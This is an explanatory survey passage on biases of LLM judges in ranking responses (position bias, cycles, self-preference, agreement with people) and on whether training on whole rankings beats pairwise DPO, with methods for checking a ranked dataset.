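When a judge rates each response separately, the other responses can't affect the score, but the judge's instructions still can. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, changed the order in which the instructions list the possible scores, for example from 1–5 to 5–1. Each score appeared equally often in each position, so an unbiased judge would choose the last-listed score about 20% of the time. On a set of news summaries, Gemma 3 27B chose the last-listed score 31% of the time and the first-listed score 12% of the time. Across the six judges tested, reordering the scores changed which response ranked first on 15% to 41% of prompts.

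Researchers usually counter position bias by shuffling the responses for every request. This stops a dataset from systematically favoring one position, but each ranking still depends on the order in which the responses were presented. *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking* (Bito, Ren and He, 2026) reports the same problem in recommendation lists, where a judge can favor no position on average and still return inconsistent rankings.

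To improve the individual rankings, developers can show the judge each set in several orders and average its rankings, though this takes proportionally more judge calls. A few orders may be enough. In the experiment with reordered scores, among the judges that benefited from averaging, three orders gave about two-thirds of the improvement in agreement with people that ten orders gave, and five gave about 85%. For pairs, developers can show the judge both orders and record a tie if its verdicts differ.

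### Cycles

A judge that compares responses two at a time may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which no ranking can represent. One possible cause is that the criteria change between comparisons, as in the cycles that Chen and colleagues created from HelpSteer's scores.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, built test sets on this principle from UltraFeedback's separate ratings of four qualities. They looked for responses to the same prompt that form a cycle when the quality being compared changes from pair to pair. They built four sets, each using three of the four qualities and containing 216 to 363 instances. Like the HelpSteer cycles, these cycles come from switching qualities and don't show that the judge contradicted itself.

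A reward model based on the Bradley–Terry formula correctly predicted 50% to 63% of the preferences in these sets. The researchers describe this as similar to random guessing, though a model that gives each response a single score can't do better than 67%. Such a model ranks the responses, and any ranking of three responses gets at least one of the three preferences in a cycle wrong. The researchers' own model, which represents each response with several numbers, reached 100%, though they trained and tested it on different pairs from the same sets.

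Judge models also produce cycles on their own. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026), which presents a collection of 1.3 million human preferences between long answers, tested how often three judges' preferences were cyclic. The rate was 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 Scout and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Flipping a coin for each pair would produce a cycle 25% of the time, and annotators as variable as those in the egg example would produce one about 9% of the time.

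Ties cause a related problem. *TrustJudge* (2025) found that most contradictions in its tests involved ties, as when a judge rates A and B equal and B and C equal but prefers A to C. A judge that ignores small differences would be expected to do this. If three responses deserve scores of 4.8, 4.6 and 4.4 and the judge detects only gaps of at least 0.3, it will report two ties and one preference.

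Repeating comparisons would remove most cycles if they were only random noise around one underlying order. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested the noise explanation with seven open-weight models. The models repeatedly chose between jokes, people in moral dilemmas, cities by population and isotopes by half-life, with the wording, order and labels varied. Under the noise explanation, a model that usually prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C at least as often as it makes either of those choices. In nearly every combination of model and task, violations of this rule were too large for noise to explain.

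A mixture of several rankings often fits a model's choices better than a single ranking does. For example, DeepSeek-R1 14B's answers about US cities fit a mixture in which Denver is third in some rankings and 41st in the main one. This result may not carry over to chatbot responses, which are more complex than city names. But it is a reason to doubt that averaging more runs always brings a ranking closer to a single consistent standard.

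Asking the judge for a complete ranking or separate scores only hides cyclic preferences. A developer can estimate how common cycles are by having the judge compare every pair of responses within a sample of sets. To turn cyclic preferences into a ranking, the developer can use the ranked-pairs rule from OpenAssistant or reverse the fewest comparisons needed to remove every cycle, a kind of repair that *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) mentions. Earlier research cited in *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) found that cycles are most likely among responses of similar quality, so recording a tie may often be more accurate than either repair.

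### Preference for a model's own output

Judge models may also favor their own writing. Devine cites earlier research in which GPT-4 rated its own responses higher than people did. This bias is a particular risk when a list mixes responses from people and models. A judge might rank an expert's answer below its own, and a developer would then train a model to avoid the better answer.

One proposed reason that language models favor their own writing is that it is predictable to them. Models tend to prefer text with low perplexity, meaning text whose words they would have predicted, according to a 2024 study cited in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* A model's own writing, and that of closely related models, usually has low perplexity for it. If this explanation is right, removing the models' names from the responses won't help, because the preference comes from the text itself.

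A model's bias toward its own responses is hard to measure from its rankings alone. In Devine's data, GPT-4 gave its own responses an average rank of about 2.6 out of seven, while the runner-up, Command R+, averaged 3.7. As with the Apertus judge, some of this lead may be deserved. To separate bias from quality, researchers need people to rank the same responses. For instance, if people ranked GPT-4's responses at 3.2 on average, the difference of 0.6 would be an estimate of the bias.

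The simplest remedy is to leave the judge's own responses out of the candidate set, but this may remove some of the best answers. Developers can also use a judge from another model family or combine several judges. *Who can we trust?* (2026) proposes estimating how reliable each judge is on each comparison and weighting the verdicts accordingly. This method works less well if all the judges share a bias.

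### When the same models write, rank and grade

A model's preference for familiar text matters more when related models are used at several stages. In Devine's study, GPT-4 wrote one of the seven responses and ranked all of them, and GPT-4 Turbo graded the trained model. Devine acknowledges that the trained model may therefore have learned GPT-4's preferences rather than people's.

Tests with fixed answers can reveal some problems that a model's grades miss. Training on all of Devine's data raised the average grade GPT-4 Turbo gave by 0.29 points but lowered the score on the reading test by 13 percentage points. Another of Devine's experiments suggests, though, that the higher grades didn't come only from imitating GPT-4. A model trained with GPT-4's response always as the winner and GPT-3.5's always as the loser got lower grades than one trained on the full ranked dataset.

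Haldar and colleagues used the same reward model to rank the responses and to evaluate the results. Their main measures show how well a trained model reproduces the reward model's order on test lists, so learning the reward model's mistakes would raise the score. They also had GPT-4.1-mini compare the trained models' answers with those of the original models. This check is more independent, but it still doesn't involve people.

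UltraFeedback shows what human evaluation can add. Cui and colleagues trained a chatbot with a reward model that had learned partly from GPT-4's ratings, then compared the chatbot's answers with those of older OpenAI models. The judges were GPT-4, Claude 3 Sonnet and three students. The table gives the chatbot's win rate on the 266 comparisons for which at least two students agreed.

| Judge | AlpacaEval | Evol-Instruct | UltraChat | Average |
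|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 83.9% | 57.1% | 61.0% | 67.3% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 95.1% | 59.6% | 73.5% | 76.1% |
| Students | 78.5% | 68.1% | 46.3% | 64.3% |

On average, GPT-4's result is close to the students', partly because its errors happened to offset each other. It was 11 points too low on one test and 15 too high on another. Claude, which had played no part in the ratings, was further from the students on average. Choosing an unrelated judge avoids one source of circularity but doesn't ensure accuracy.

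### Agreement with people and among people

A model judge can't agree perfectly with people who disagree with each other, so its agreement with them needs to be compared with their agreement with each other. The last column of the next table uses the same scale as the earlier figures for human annotators, but the sources correct for chance in slightly different ways, so small differences between their figures mean little.

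| Source | Who agreed | Agreement | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | Two students | 55–58% | 0.34 |
| Cui and colleagues | GPT-4 and one student | 60% | 0.40 |
| Cui and colleagues | GPT-4 and the majority of students | 69% | 0.53 |
| InstructGPT | Two trained labelers | 73% | 0.45 |
| Norman and colleagues | 21 judges and human experts | 79–85%, without human ties | 0.38–0.51 |
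| Jahan and colleagues | Three judges and human choices | 68–69% | 0.37–0.39 |

Judge models agree with people about as well as people agree with one another. Norman and colleagues report high agreement percentages, but these exclude comparisons that people called ties, so they need careful reading. A judge that matched 85% of evenly split choices between two responses would score 0.70 after correction for chance, but the reported score for Gemini 3.1 Pro is 0.51. The lower corrected scores probably reflect how badly judges predict ties.

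Better models agree with human preferences only slightly more often. On MT-Bench, GPT-4o from 2024 had a corrected score of 0.45 and GPT-5.4 from 2026 had 0.46. Judges have improved much more at recognizing objectively correct answers. On JudgeBench, which tests this ability, the same two models scored 0.31 and 0.61, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.88. Disagreement among people seems to limit how well any judge can predict preferences, so model-made rankings are probably more reliable for mathematics than for tone.

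Jahan and colleagues found similar limits with a much simpler method, a statistical model that combined nine features of each answer, such as coherence and completeness. It predicted people's choices 68% of the time, compared with 69% for GPT-4o.

### Whose ranking is it?

Agreement figures also don't show which people a judge agrees with. In Cui and colleagues' study, GPT-4 matched the students' majority view more often than it matched any individual student. A judge that predicts the majority well is useful for some purposes, but a dataset of its rankings doesn't show whether anyone disagreed.

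Labeling a dataset with a model can hide disagreement among people. In the moral dilemmas studied by Chawla and colleagues, people chose whom a runaway car should sacrifice, and a mixture of three rankings described their choices. The largest, with 59% of the weight, favors sparing children and pregnant women. Another, with 26%, favors sparing people of high status, such as doctors and executives, and the third, with 15%, follows neither pattern. Gemma 4 31B's choices fit a single ranking similar to the largest one. If it labeled a dataset of such dilemmas, the labels would not reflect the other two rankings.

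Running a judge repeatedly doesn't recover these views, because variation between runs may not resemble disagreement between people. For example, Gemma 3 12B's choices fit a mixture of rankings, but none of these clearly matched a human ranking. Mixtures of reward models, such as PersonalLLM's, produce varied rankings, but these also need to be checked against people's rankings. Where opinions differ, the safest remedy is to collect rankings from several people and publish each one separately.

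### How to check a dataset

Anyone with access to the judge can test a ranked dataset using Kendall's τ, the measure that CARE's researchers used:

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{K(K-1)/2}$$

Here $C$ is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, $D$ is the number they put in opposite orders, and the denominator is the total number of pairs. The result runs from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones. If neither ranking has ties, the share of pairs in the same order is $(1+\tau)/2$. For rankings with ties, statistical software offers a variant called τ-b.

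Suppose a judge first ranks the four egg responses 1-2-3-4. After a shuffle it ranks them 2-1-3-4, and a person ranks them 1-3-4-2.

| Rankings compared | Same order | Opposite order | τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's first and second | 5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Judge's first and the person's | 4 | 2 | 0.33 |
| Judge's second and the person's | 3 | 3 | 0 |

A single prompt proves little. With four responses, two random rankings have a τ of at least 0.67 one time in six. A sample of 200 prompts brings the standard error of the average down to roughly 0.03. The check has four steps:

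1. Draw 200 prompts at random, without leaving out sets whose responses look similar.
2. Have the judge rank each set five times with the responses in a new order each time, and average τ over all pairs of runs.
3. Have two people independently rank 100 of the sets, without seeing the judge's ranking or who wrote each response.
4. Compute the average τ between the two people, and between each person and the ranking stored in the dataset.

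At five minutes per set, the human rankings would take about 17 hours in total. Showing people the judge's ranking and asking whether they agree would be faster, but they may accept an order they would never have chosen themselves. *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both* checked its judge this way, and the judge scored 14 out of 18.

The average τ between runs measures how stable the judge is. A judge with an average of about 0.44 is only as consistent as two annotators who follow the Plackett–Luce formula in the egg example. Repeating some requests without shuffling the responses tests whether presentation order causes the inconsistency. If τ is close to 1 for identical requests and much lower for shuffled ones, position bias is the main cause, and averaging over several orders should help. Reward models that score each response separately pass this stability check automatically, so their errors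 can be detected only by comparison with the human rankings.

The dataset's agreement with each person should be compared with the two people's agreement with each other, not with a fixed target. CARE's annotators reached 0.71 to 0.77, but they were ranking responses from models of very different ability. If the dataset agrees with each person about as well as the two people agree with each other, its rankings are roughly as useful as another annotator's. If it agrees much less, the judge probably has a systematic bias, and the sets with the lowest τ are the place to look for it.

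Length is worth checking first because the check needs no extra labeling. In Jahan and colleagues' test, GPT-4o picked the longer answer in 248 of the 419 cases where its choice differed from people's. The developer can then compare the average ranks that people and the judge model give to each model's responses. If the judge ranks its own model family much higher than people do, the developer can remove those responses or rank the sets again with a different judge.

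## Whether training on whole rankings beats training on pairs

A developer with a ranked dataset can split each ranking into pairs and use ordinary DPO or reward-model software, or use a loss function that takes in the whole ranking at once. In statistical theory, training on the whole ranking is better, though by less than the number of implied pairs suggests. Experiments comparing the two methods often changed the data along with the loss function, which makes the effects of each hard to separate.

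### Three ways to split a ranking

Suppose an annotator ranks the four egg responses 1-2-3-4. The table shows three common ways to reduce this ranking to pairs. Its last two columns assume that the annotator follows the Plackett–Luce model with scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, and so would sometimes rank the same responses differently.

| Reduction | Pairs from the ranking 1-2-3-4 | Pairs that match the true order | Odds of 1 beating 4 in the resulting pairs |
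|---|---|---|---|
| Best against worst | 1 over 4 | 95% | 264 to 1 |
| Best against a random other | 1 over 2, 1 over 3 or 1 over 4 | 83% | 20 to 1 |
| All pairs | All six | 82% | 20 to 1 |

Pairing the best response with the worst, as the Apertus team and CARE's researchers did, gives the most reliable labels but exaggerates the differences between responses. Responses 1 and 4 are three points apart, which should mean odds of 20 to 1 in favor of response 1. But this method pairs them only when one ranks first and the other last, so response 4 can win only if it ranks first and response 1 ranks last. These pairs alone imply a gap of 5.6 points instead of 3. The order is still right, but DPO may move the policy further from the reference model than the preferences justify.

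Pairing the best response with a random other one keeps the correct odds and gives the model some harder comparisons. Hugging Face used this method on UltraFeedback's ratings to train its Zephyr chatbot in 2023. Like pairing the best response with the worst, it yields one pair per prompt and loses the order of the remaining responses.

Training on all pairs from a ranking, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, keeps the whole order. However, the loss function treats related pairs as if they were independent, and training takes more computation unless the software processes each response only once.

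### What treating pairs as independent costs

The six pair probabilities for the egg responses multiply to about 0.29 ($0.73^3 \times 0.88^2 \times 0.95$), slightly below the Plackett–Luce probability of 0.31. The products for all 24 possible orders add up to only 0.72, and the remaining 0.28 is the probability that the pairwise choices form a cycle.

Some of the six pairs also follow from the others, but the pairwise loss counts each one as a new observation.

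Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, compared the two approaches for a simple reward model that scores a response with a weighted sum of fixed features. They proved that training on all pairs and training on the Plackett–Luce probability both recover the true scores as the number of rankings grows. With a limited number of rankings, however, the estimates from pairs vary more around the true scores. In simulations with up to 500 rankings, the Plackett–Luce estimates had smaller errors, and the advantage was larger when each ranking covered nine responses than when it covered four.

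The loss is easy to calculate when all the responses are equally good. Choosing the best of $r$ responses then provides $1 - 1/r$ units of Fisher information about the scores, so a pairwise comparison provides half a unit. (Fisher information is the quantity behind the $p(1-p)$ rule for pairs.) A ranking is a series of such choices, so it provides the sum of their information. The next table gives the number of independent pairwise comparisons each label is equivalent to.

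| Label | Four responses | Nine responses |
|---|---|---|
| Best response only | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Top two in order | 2.8 | 3.5 |
| Full ranking, Plackett–Luce loss | 3.8 | 12.3 |
| Full ranking, all-pairs loss | 3.6 | 10.8 |
| Number of pairs the ranking implies | 6 | 36 |

With four responses per ranking, a developer who trains on all pairs needs about 6% more rankings to get scores as accurate as those from training on whole rankings. With nine responses, the developer needs about 14% more. These figures assume that the responses have equal scores, and would change if the scores differed. For the short lists in most datasets, splitting a ranking into all its pairs appears to lose only a modest amount of information, while keeping only one pair loses much more.

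The Plackett–Luce loss is guaranteed this advantage only if people's rankings follow the Plackett–Luce model. More accurate scores also don't guarantee a better language model. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao constructed an example in which always choosing the response with the highest estimated score gives poor results however much data there is, because a rarely compared response can get a high score by chance.

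### Why a larger choice may teach little

By the same calculation, picking the best of any number of equally good responses is never worth more than two pairwise comparisons. A larger set offers more information about which response is best but also gives more responses a chance to win by luck. In the egg example, response 1 wins 73% of the time against response 2 alone, but only 64% of the time against all three others.

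Saha and Gopalan (2020), in *Best-item Learning in Random Utility Models with Subset Choices*, found a similar limit for finding a nearly best item in a large pool. Their algorithm repeatedly shows a subset of the pool and learns only which item wins. The number of rounds it needs grows with the size of the pool but doesn't fall when the subsets get larger. They proved that no algorithm can do much better in general. The result covers several kinds of random variation in people's judgments, including the kind that leads to the Plackett–Luce model.

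Ranking more positions helps because each one adds another choice. In the table, picking the winner from nine responses is equivalent to 1.8 comparisons, and ranking the top two is equivalent to 3.5. Each further position adds almost as much until few responses remain. This favors top-k rankings over best-of-K choices, provided annotators can order the runners-up as reliably as they pick the winner.

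The conclusion about winners depends on how mistakes increase with the size of the set. *Faster Convergence with Multiway Preferences* (Saha, Feldman and colleagues, 2023) assumes instead that the judge finds the true best option with the same probability however many options there are. The paper studies how to find a function's minimum by asking which of several points has the lowest value. Under this assumption, learning the winner among $m$ points speeds up the search by a factor of about $\log m$, while comparing $m$ separate pairs at once speeds it up by a factor of $m$.

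Human annotators probably fall between these two assumptions. Having more answers on the screen won't often make an attentive person overlook an obviously better one, but they may well choose almost at random among several good ones.

### What three options reveal about groups

Both losses compared so far assume that everyone shares one set of scores. When people's preferences differ, adding a third response to a comparison can provide information that pairs can't.

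*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) considers a dataset in which each person gives a single judgment. If the population is divided into two opposed halves, as in the earlier example, the judgments on every pair may split 50–50, and the data then doesn't show the division.

Suppose half of users like long answers and half like short ones. The first half score a long, a medium and a short answer 2, 0 and −2, and the second half score them −2, 0 and 2.

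| What the population is like | Any pair | Best of three: long | Medium | Short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two opposed groups | 50–50 | 44% | 12% | 44% |
| Nobody has a preference | 50–50 | 33% | 33% | 33% |

A best-of-three choice distinguishes these populations because few people in the opposed groups pick the medium answer. A full ranking isn't necessary.

Chidambaram and colleagues apply a theorem from economics to show that three-way choices can identify the whole distribution of preferences, even if each person makes only one choice. The theorem requires that people's scores be weighted sums of known features, that the responses vary enough in those features, and that what people see not depend on their preferences. Most conversations in Community Alignment violate the last condition because annotators wrote their own prompts. The prompts for which at least ten people judged the same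 responses are better suited to this analysis.

Collecting many different pairs from each person also works in principle, but the number required grows with the number of features, so it could be very large for a realistic reward model. Asking people to repeat a comparison is less helpful. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) proves that, for any fixed number of repetitions, two populations can produce identical data but have opposite rankings on average. This is a worst-case result, and real populations may be easier to tell apart.

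Researchers who don't identify the groups can train a model toward the wrong target. Suppose 70% of users score response A one point above response B, and the other 30% score B three points above A. Response A then wins about 53% of comparisons, even though B has the higher average score. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that standard RLHF and DPO can't generally find the policy with the highest average reward in such cases. DPO instead favors responses that win the largest share of comparisons.

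An even split can also come from people who had no preference but had to choose, like the Arena users who picked a winner between two greetings. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) examines when pairwise data can distinguish such forced choices from lasting differences between people. Letting annotators declare a tie may therefore help as much as adding a third response.

Chidambaram and colleagues tested their idea on three kinds of simulated user, each defined by personality traits. Two kinds had exactly opposite preferences, and every user chose once from two or three phrases. Their method, EM-DPO, alternates between estimating which group each user belongs to and training a separate model for each group. The table shows how often the model that best suited each group preferred the same phrase as the group's members.

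| Training | Group 1 | Group 2, opposite of group 1 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO, one model | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |
| EM-DPO on pairs | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| EM-DPO on three-way choices | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| DPO with known groups and more data | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

Training on three-way choices improved results for the two opposed groups but slightly worsened them for the third, which did best with ordinary DPO. Even for the opposed groups, the models did far worse than was possible when researchers knew which group each user belonged to. The users were also designed to create the problem that pairs can't solve, so the experiment doesn't show how common that problem is among real people.

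### Separating the loss from the data

Tang and Feng provide the most detailed comparison of pairs and rankings for training a language model directly. They derived three kinds of training data from the same reward-model rankings of five responses: best-and-worst pairs, best-of-five choices and top-2 rankings. They trained on each kind using two families of loss functions.

One family is DPO and its Plackett–Luce extension. The other uses a version of the Mallows model, in which a response's chance of being picked depends only on its position in an underlying ranking. The probability of picking the response in position $j$ is

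$$\frac{\phi^{\,j-1}}{1 + \phi + \dots + \phi^{K-1}}$$

where $\phi$ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how variable people's choices are. If $\phi$ is 0.5, the four egg responses have probabilities of 0.53, 0.27, 0.13 and 0.07. In a pair, the better response wins two-thirds of the time, whether the comparison is six minutes against twelve or against a slightly worse answer.

For a pair, the resulting loss is

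$$-\log \phi(x)\;\sigma\big(s(y_l) - s(y_w)\big)$$

where $s(y)$ is the same score as in DPO and $\phi(x)$ varies by prompt. The loss gives more weight to prompts with a small $\phi$, for which preferences should be more consistent. It also reacts differently to mistakes. If the model scores the losing response four points above the winner, DPO pushes almost as hard as it can to correct this, with a slope of 0.98. The slope of the Mallows loss, before the prompt's weight, is only 0.02. It is largest, at 0.25, when the scores are equal. This limits the damage from wrong labels, but it may also leave some of the model's worst mistakes uncorrected.

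The next table shows the results for Llama 3 8B. GPT-4.1-mini judged the responses for the first three columns of scores, and GPT-5-mini judged them for the last, which repeats the Arena-Hard test. SimPO, another pairwise method, scores a response by its average log-probability per token, so that length alone doesn't change the score.

| Loss | Training record | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | Arena-Hard, newer judge |
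|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | None | 24.4 | 24.8 | 23.6 | 20.9 |
| DPO | Best against worst | 40.2 | 41.2 | 32.6 | 25.9 |
| DPO | All pairs from the top-2 ranking | 38.5 | 33.0 | 29.6 | Not reported |
| SimPO | Best against worst | 38.8 | 44.2 | 33.5 | 27.2 |
| Plackett–Luce | Best of five | 48.1 | 41.3 | 35.6 | 25.1 |
| Plackett–Luce | Top two of five | 47.7 | 40.1 | 35.8 | 24.9 |
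| Mallows | Best against worst | 48.7 | 39.3 | 36.5 | 27.4 |
| Mallows | Best of five | 51.2 | 39.2 | 36.3 | 25.4 |
| Mallows | Top two of five | 53.0 | 42.0 | 37.2 | 25.8 |

The AlpacaEval win rate was 12.8 points higher with the Mallows loss on top-2 rankings than with ordinary DPO. Switching the loss while still training on pairs raised it by 8.5 points, about two-thirds of the gain, and then adding the rankings raised it by the other 4.3.

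However, the split depends on which change comes first, because their effects overlap. Going from DPO on pairs to its Plackett–Luce extension on top-2 rankings adds 7.5 points, and then switching to the Mallows loss adds another 5.3. Most headline comparisons make both changes at once, so they provide little evidence about the value of rankings.

The benefit of rankings is also much less clear on the other measures. On AlpacaEval's length-controlled score, which corrects for judges' preference for longer answers, the Plackett–Luce models did no better than DPO trained on pairs, and SimPO came first. Part of the gain in the raw win rate therefore probably came from longer answers. Models trained with the Mallows loss scored 2.6 points higher with top-2 rankings than with pairs, but still below SimPO.

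With GPT-5-mini as the judge, the Mallows loss did slightly better on pairs than on top-2 rankings (27.4 against 25.8), and both Plackett–Luce models scored below ordinary DPO. These differences are small given margins of error of about 1.5 points either way. The results suggest that the advantage of rankings depends on the judge or is too small for the test to detect reliably.

Tang and Feng's results for their other two models are inconclusive. On Gemma 2 9B, the Mallows loss with top-2 rankings beat DPO on the raw AlpacaEval score (59.8 against 56.1) but not on the length-controlled one (55.6 against 58.0). On Mistral 7B, it beat SimPO on both AlpacaEval scores but lost to it on Arena-Hard. The researchers didn't report results for the Mallows loss with pairs for either model on these tests, so we can't tell how much the rankings contributed.

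### Splitting and ranking more deeply

DPO on all seven pairs implied by each prompt's top-2 ranking did worse than DPO on a single pair, which seems to contradict the theory that training on all pairs loses little. Training took 11.5 hours instead of 1.5, and the model saw each of the top two responses four times in a single pass. This repetition may have caused overfitting, as it did for InstructGPT's reward model. If so, OpenAI's remedy of putting all of a prompt's pairs in the same batch might have removed much of the disadvantage.

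Using more of the ranking did not bring steady gains either when Tang and Feng kept the Mallows loss and varied the number of responses and the number of ranked positions.

| Responses | Ranked positions | AlpacaEval | Length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | One (a pair) | 48.7 | 39.3 | 36.5 |
| Three | One | 50.5 | 40.3 | 36.3 |
| Three | Two (full ranking) | 49.7 | 39.6 | 36.9 |
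| Five | One | 51.2 | 39.2 | 36.3 |
| Five | Two | 53.0 | 42.0 | 37.2 |
| Five | Three | 52.6 | 41.1 | 37.7 |
| Five | Four (full ranking) | 51.1 | 39.9 | 37.4 |

With five responses, training on the top two or three ranked positions worked best, and training on the full ranking did no better on the raw AlpacaEval score than training on the winner alone. Tang and Feng suggest that the order of the lower responses is harder to judge and therefore noisier. This is plausible because all five responses came from one model, and the researchers kept responses even when their reward scores were nearly equal. However, the scores of the five-response versions differ by about as much as the raw score's standard error of 1.7 points, so the exact number of positions that works best is uncertain.

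Tang and Feng also found that the Mallows loss on top-2 rankings matched DPO with only about 40% of the training data. The saving is smaller than it sounds because DPO trained on two responses per prompt and the ranking method on five, so 40% of the prompts contain as many responses as all of the pairs. A top-2 run on that much data would take about 1.4 hours, close to DPO's 1.5. Some of the saving must also come from the loss rather than the rankings, because the Mallows loss beats DPO even on pairs.

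### Pairs and rankings with the same number of steps

Haldar and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison between DPO on all pairs and its Plackett–Luce extension. Both versions trained on the same 1,675 lists of five responses. Each training step used 16 rankings in the Plackett–Luce version and the equivalent 160 pairs in the pairwise version, so both went through the data once in about 105 steps.

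The pairwise version used more computation, since 160 pairs contain 320 responses and 16 rankings contain only 80. If training on rankings still works better, extra computation can't be the reason.

The researchers measured how well each trained model reproduced the reward model's order on test lists. They ranked the five responses in each list by the average log-probability per token that the trained model assigned to them, then calculated Spearman's rank correlation between this order and the reward model's. The correlation is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones. The last column shows one version of their own method, f-RPO.

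| Model | Before training | DPO on all pairs | Plackett–Luce | f-RPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.031 | 0.100 | 0.113 | 0.149 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | −0.043 | 0.042 | 0.047 | 0.129 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.439 | 0.448 | 0.453 | 0.486 |

The Plackett–Luce loss did slightly better at every model size. For the smallest and largest models, the gap was about six times its standard error over five training runs, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. For the middle model, the gap was smaller than its standard error. The direction agrees with the theory, but a rise from 0.448 to 0.453 would hardly matter in practice.

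The choice of loss made a larger difference, as it did in Tang and Feng's experiment. This version of f-RPO gives each position in the ranking a fixed weight. For five responses, the weights are +0.40, +0.26, +0.07, −0.19 and −0.54. Training raises the scores of responses with positive weights and lowers the scores of responses with negative weights.

Training pushes hardest against the last-place response, which in these lists usually came from the same small Qwen generator. The gain from f-RPO may therefore be smaller on lists whose responses are closer in quality.

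Unlike Tang and Feng, Haldar and colleagues found that performance improved as they increased the number of ranked responses. This may be because they had discarded lists with small gaps, which left clearer distinctions at the bottom. Their main measure also scores a model on getting the entire order right, whereas a chatbot user sees only the answer the model writes.

In a separate test, GPT-4.1-mini compared the trained models' written answers with those of the untrained models. The results cover only methods that train on rankings.

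| Model | Plackett–Luce | Mallows | f-RPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 56.5% | 58.8% | 81.2% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 51.3% | 61.7% | 65.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68.9% | 83.2% | 94.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.6% | 50.8% | 55.3% |

Training the smallest model on the same rankings gave win rates from 56.5% to 81.2%, depending only on the loss. On Llama 3.1 8B, the Plackett–Luce version did no better than the untrained model. There is no win rate for DPO on pairs, so this test can't show whether any of the ranking methods lead to better answers than a pairwise method.

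### Weighting pairs by position

A loss can also use the whole ranking while still working with pairs. LiPO, a method for training on ranked lists, multiplies each pair's loss by a weight that depends on how much a mistake would harm the list as a whole. The weights come from a measure of search results called discounted cumulative gain, in which items near the top count most. For responses $i$ and $j$, the weight is

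$$\left|2^{s_i} - 2^{s_j}\right| \times \left|\frac{1}{\log(1+\tau_i)} - \frac{1}{\log(1+\tau_j)}\right|$$

Here $s_i$ is the quality label between 0 and 1, and $\tau_i$ is the position in which the model being trained currently places the response. The labels in the egg example are 0.77, 0.60, 0.40 and 0.23. If the model already ranks the responses correctly, the pair of responses 1 and 2 gets about seven times the weight of the pair of responses 3 and 4. Ordinary DPO on all pairs would weight them equally.

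In its developers' experiments, LiPO outperformed several DPO variants. Permutative Preference Alignment and the method of Zhou and colleagues use the same search measure more directly. They maximize a smooth approximation of it, because sorting makes the measure itself change in sudden jumps that are unsuitable for training. Permutative Preference Alignment also reported better results than pairwise methods, including on AlpacaEval.

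Like Tang and Feng's main comparison, these results don't isolate the value of the ranking, because a method that weights the top of the list more heavily differs from DPO in both its loss and its data. To measure that value, researchers would need to compare the method with DPO trained on all pairs, using the same responses and the same amount of training.

### What the comparisons held equal

| | Tang and Feng | Haldar and colleagues | Chidambaram and colleagues |
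|---|---|---|---|
| Source of preferences | Reward model | Reward model | Simulated users |
| Responses used per prompt or choice | Two for pairs, up to five for rankings | Five for both | Two or three |
| Labels | Different parts of the same rankings | The same full rankings | One choice per user for both |
| Computation | 2.3 times as much time for five responses | Four times as many responses processed for pairs | Not compared |
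| Measure of success | Win rates from judge models | Match with the reward model's order | Match with simulated preferences |

Tang and Feng's comparison is useful to a developer who has already generated and scored five responses and wants to know which parts of that data to train on. It doesn't show whether a fixed training budget is better spent on rankings or on pairs from more prompts. For human annotation, the relevant budget is the time annotators spend reading and judging, which none of these experiments measured.

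None of the three used rankings from people. Longer human rankings could be less useful than these experiments suggest, because people are less consistent than reward models, or more useful, because they contain real disagreements that one reward model can't reproduce. OpenAI had human rankings of up to nine responses when it trained InstructGPT's reward model, but it published a comparison of two ways to handle the pairs, not of pairs with whole rankings.
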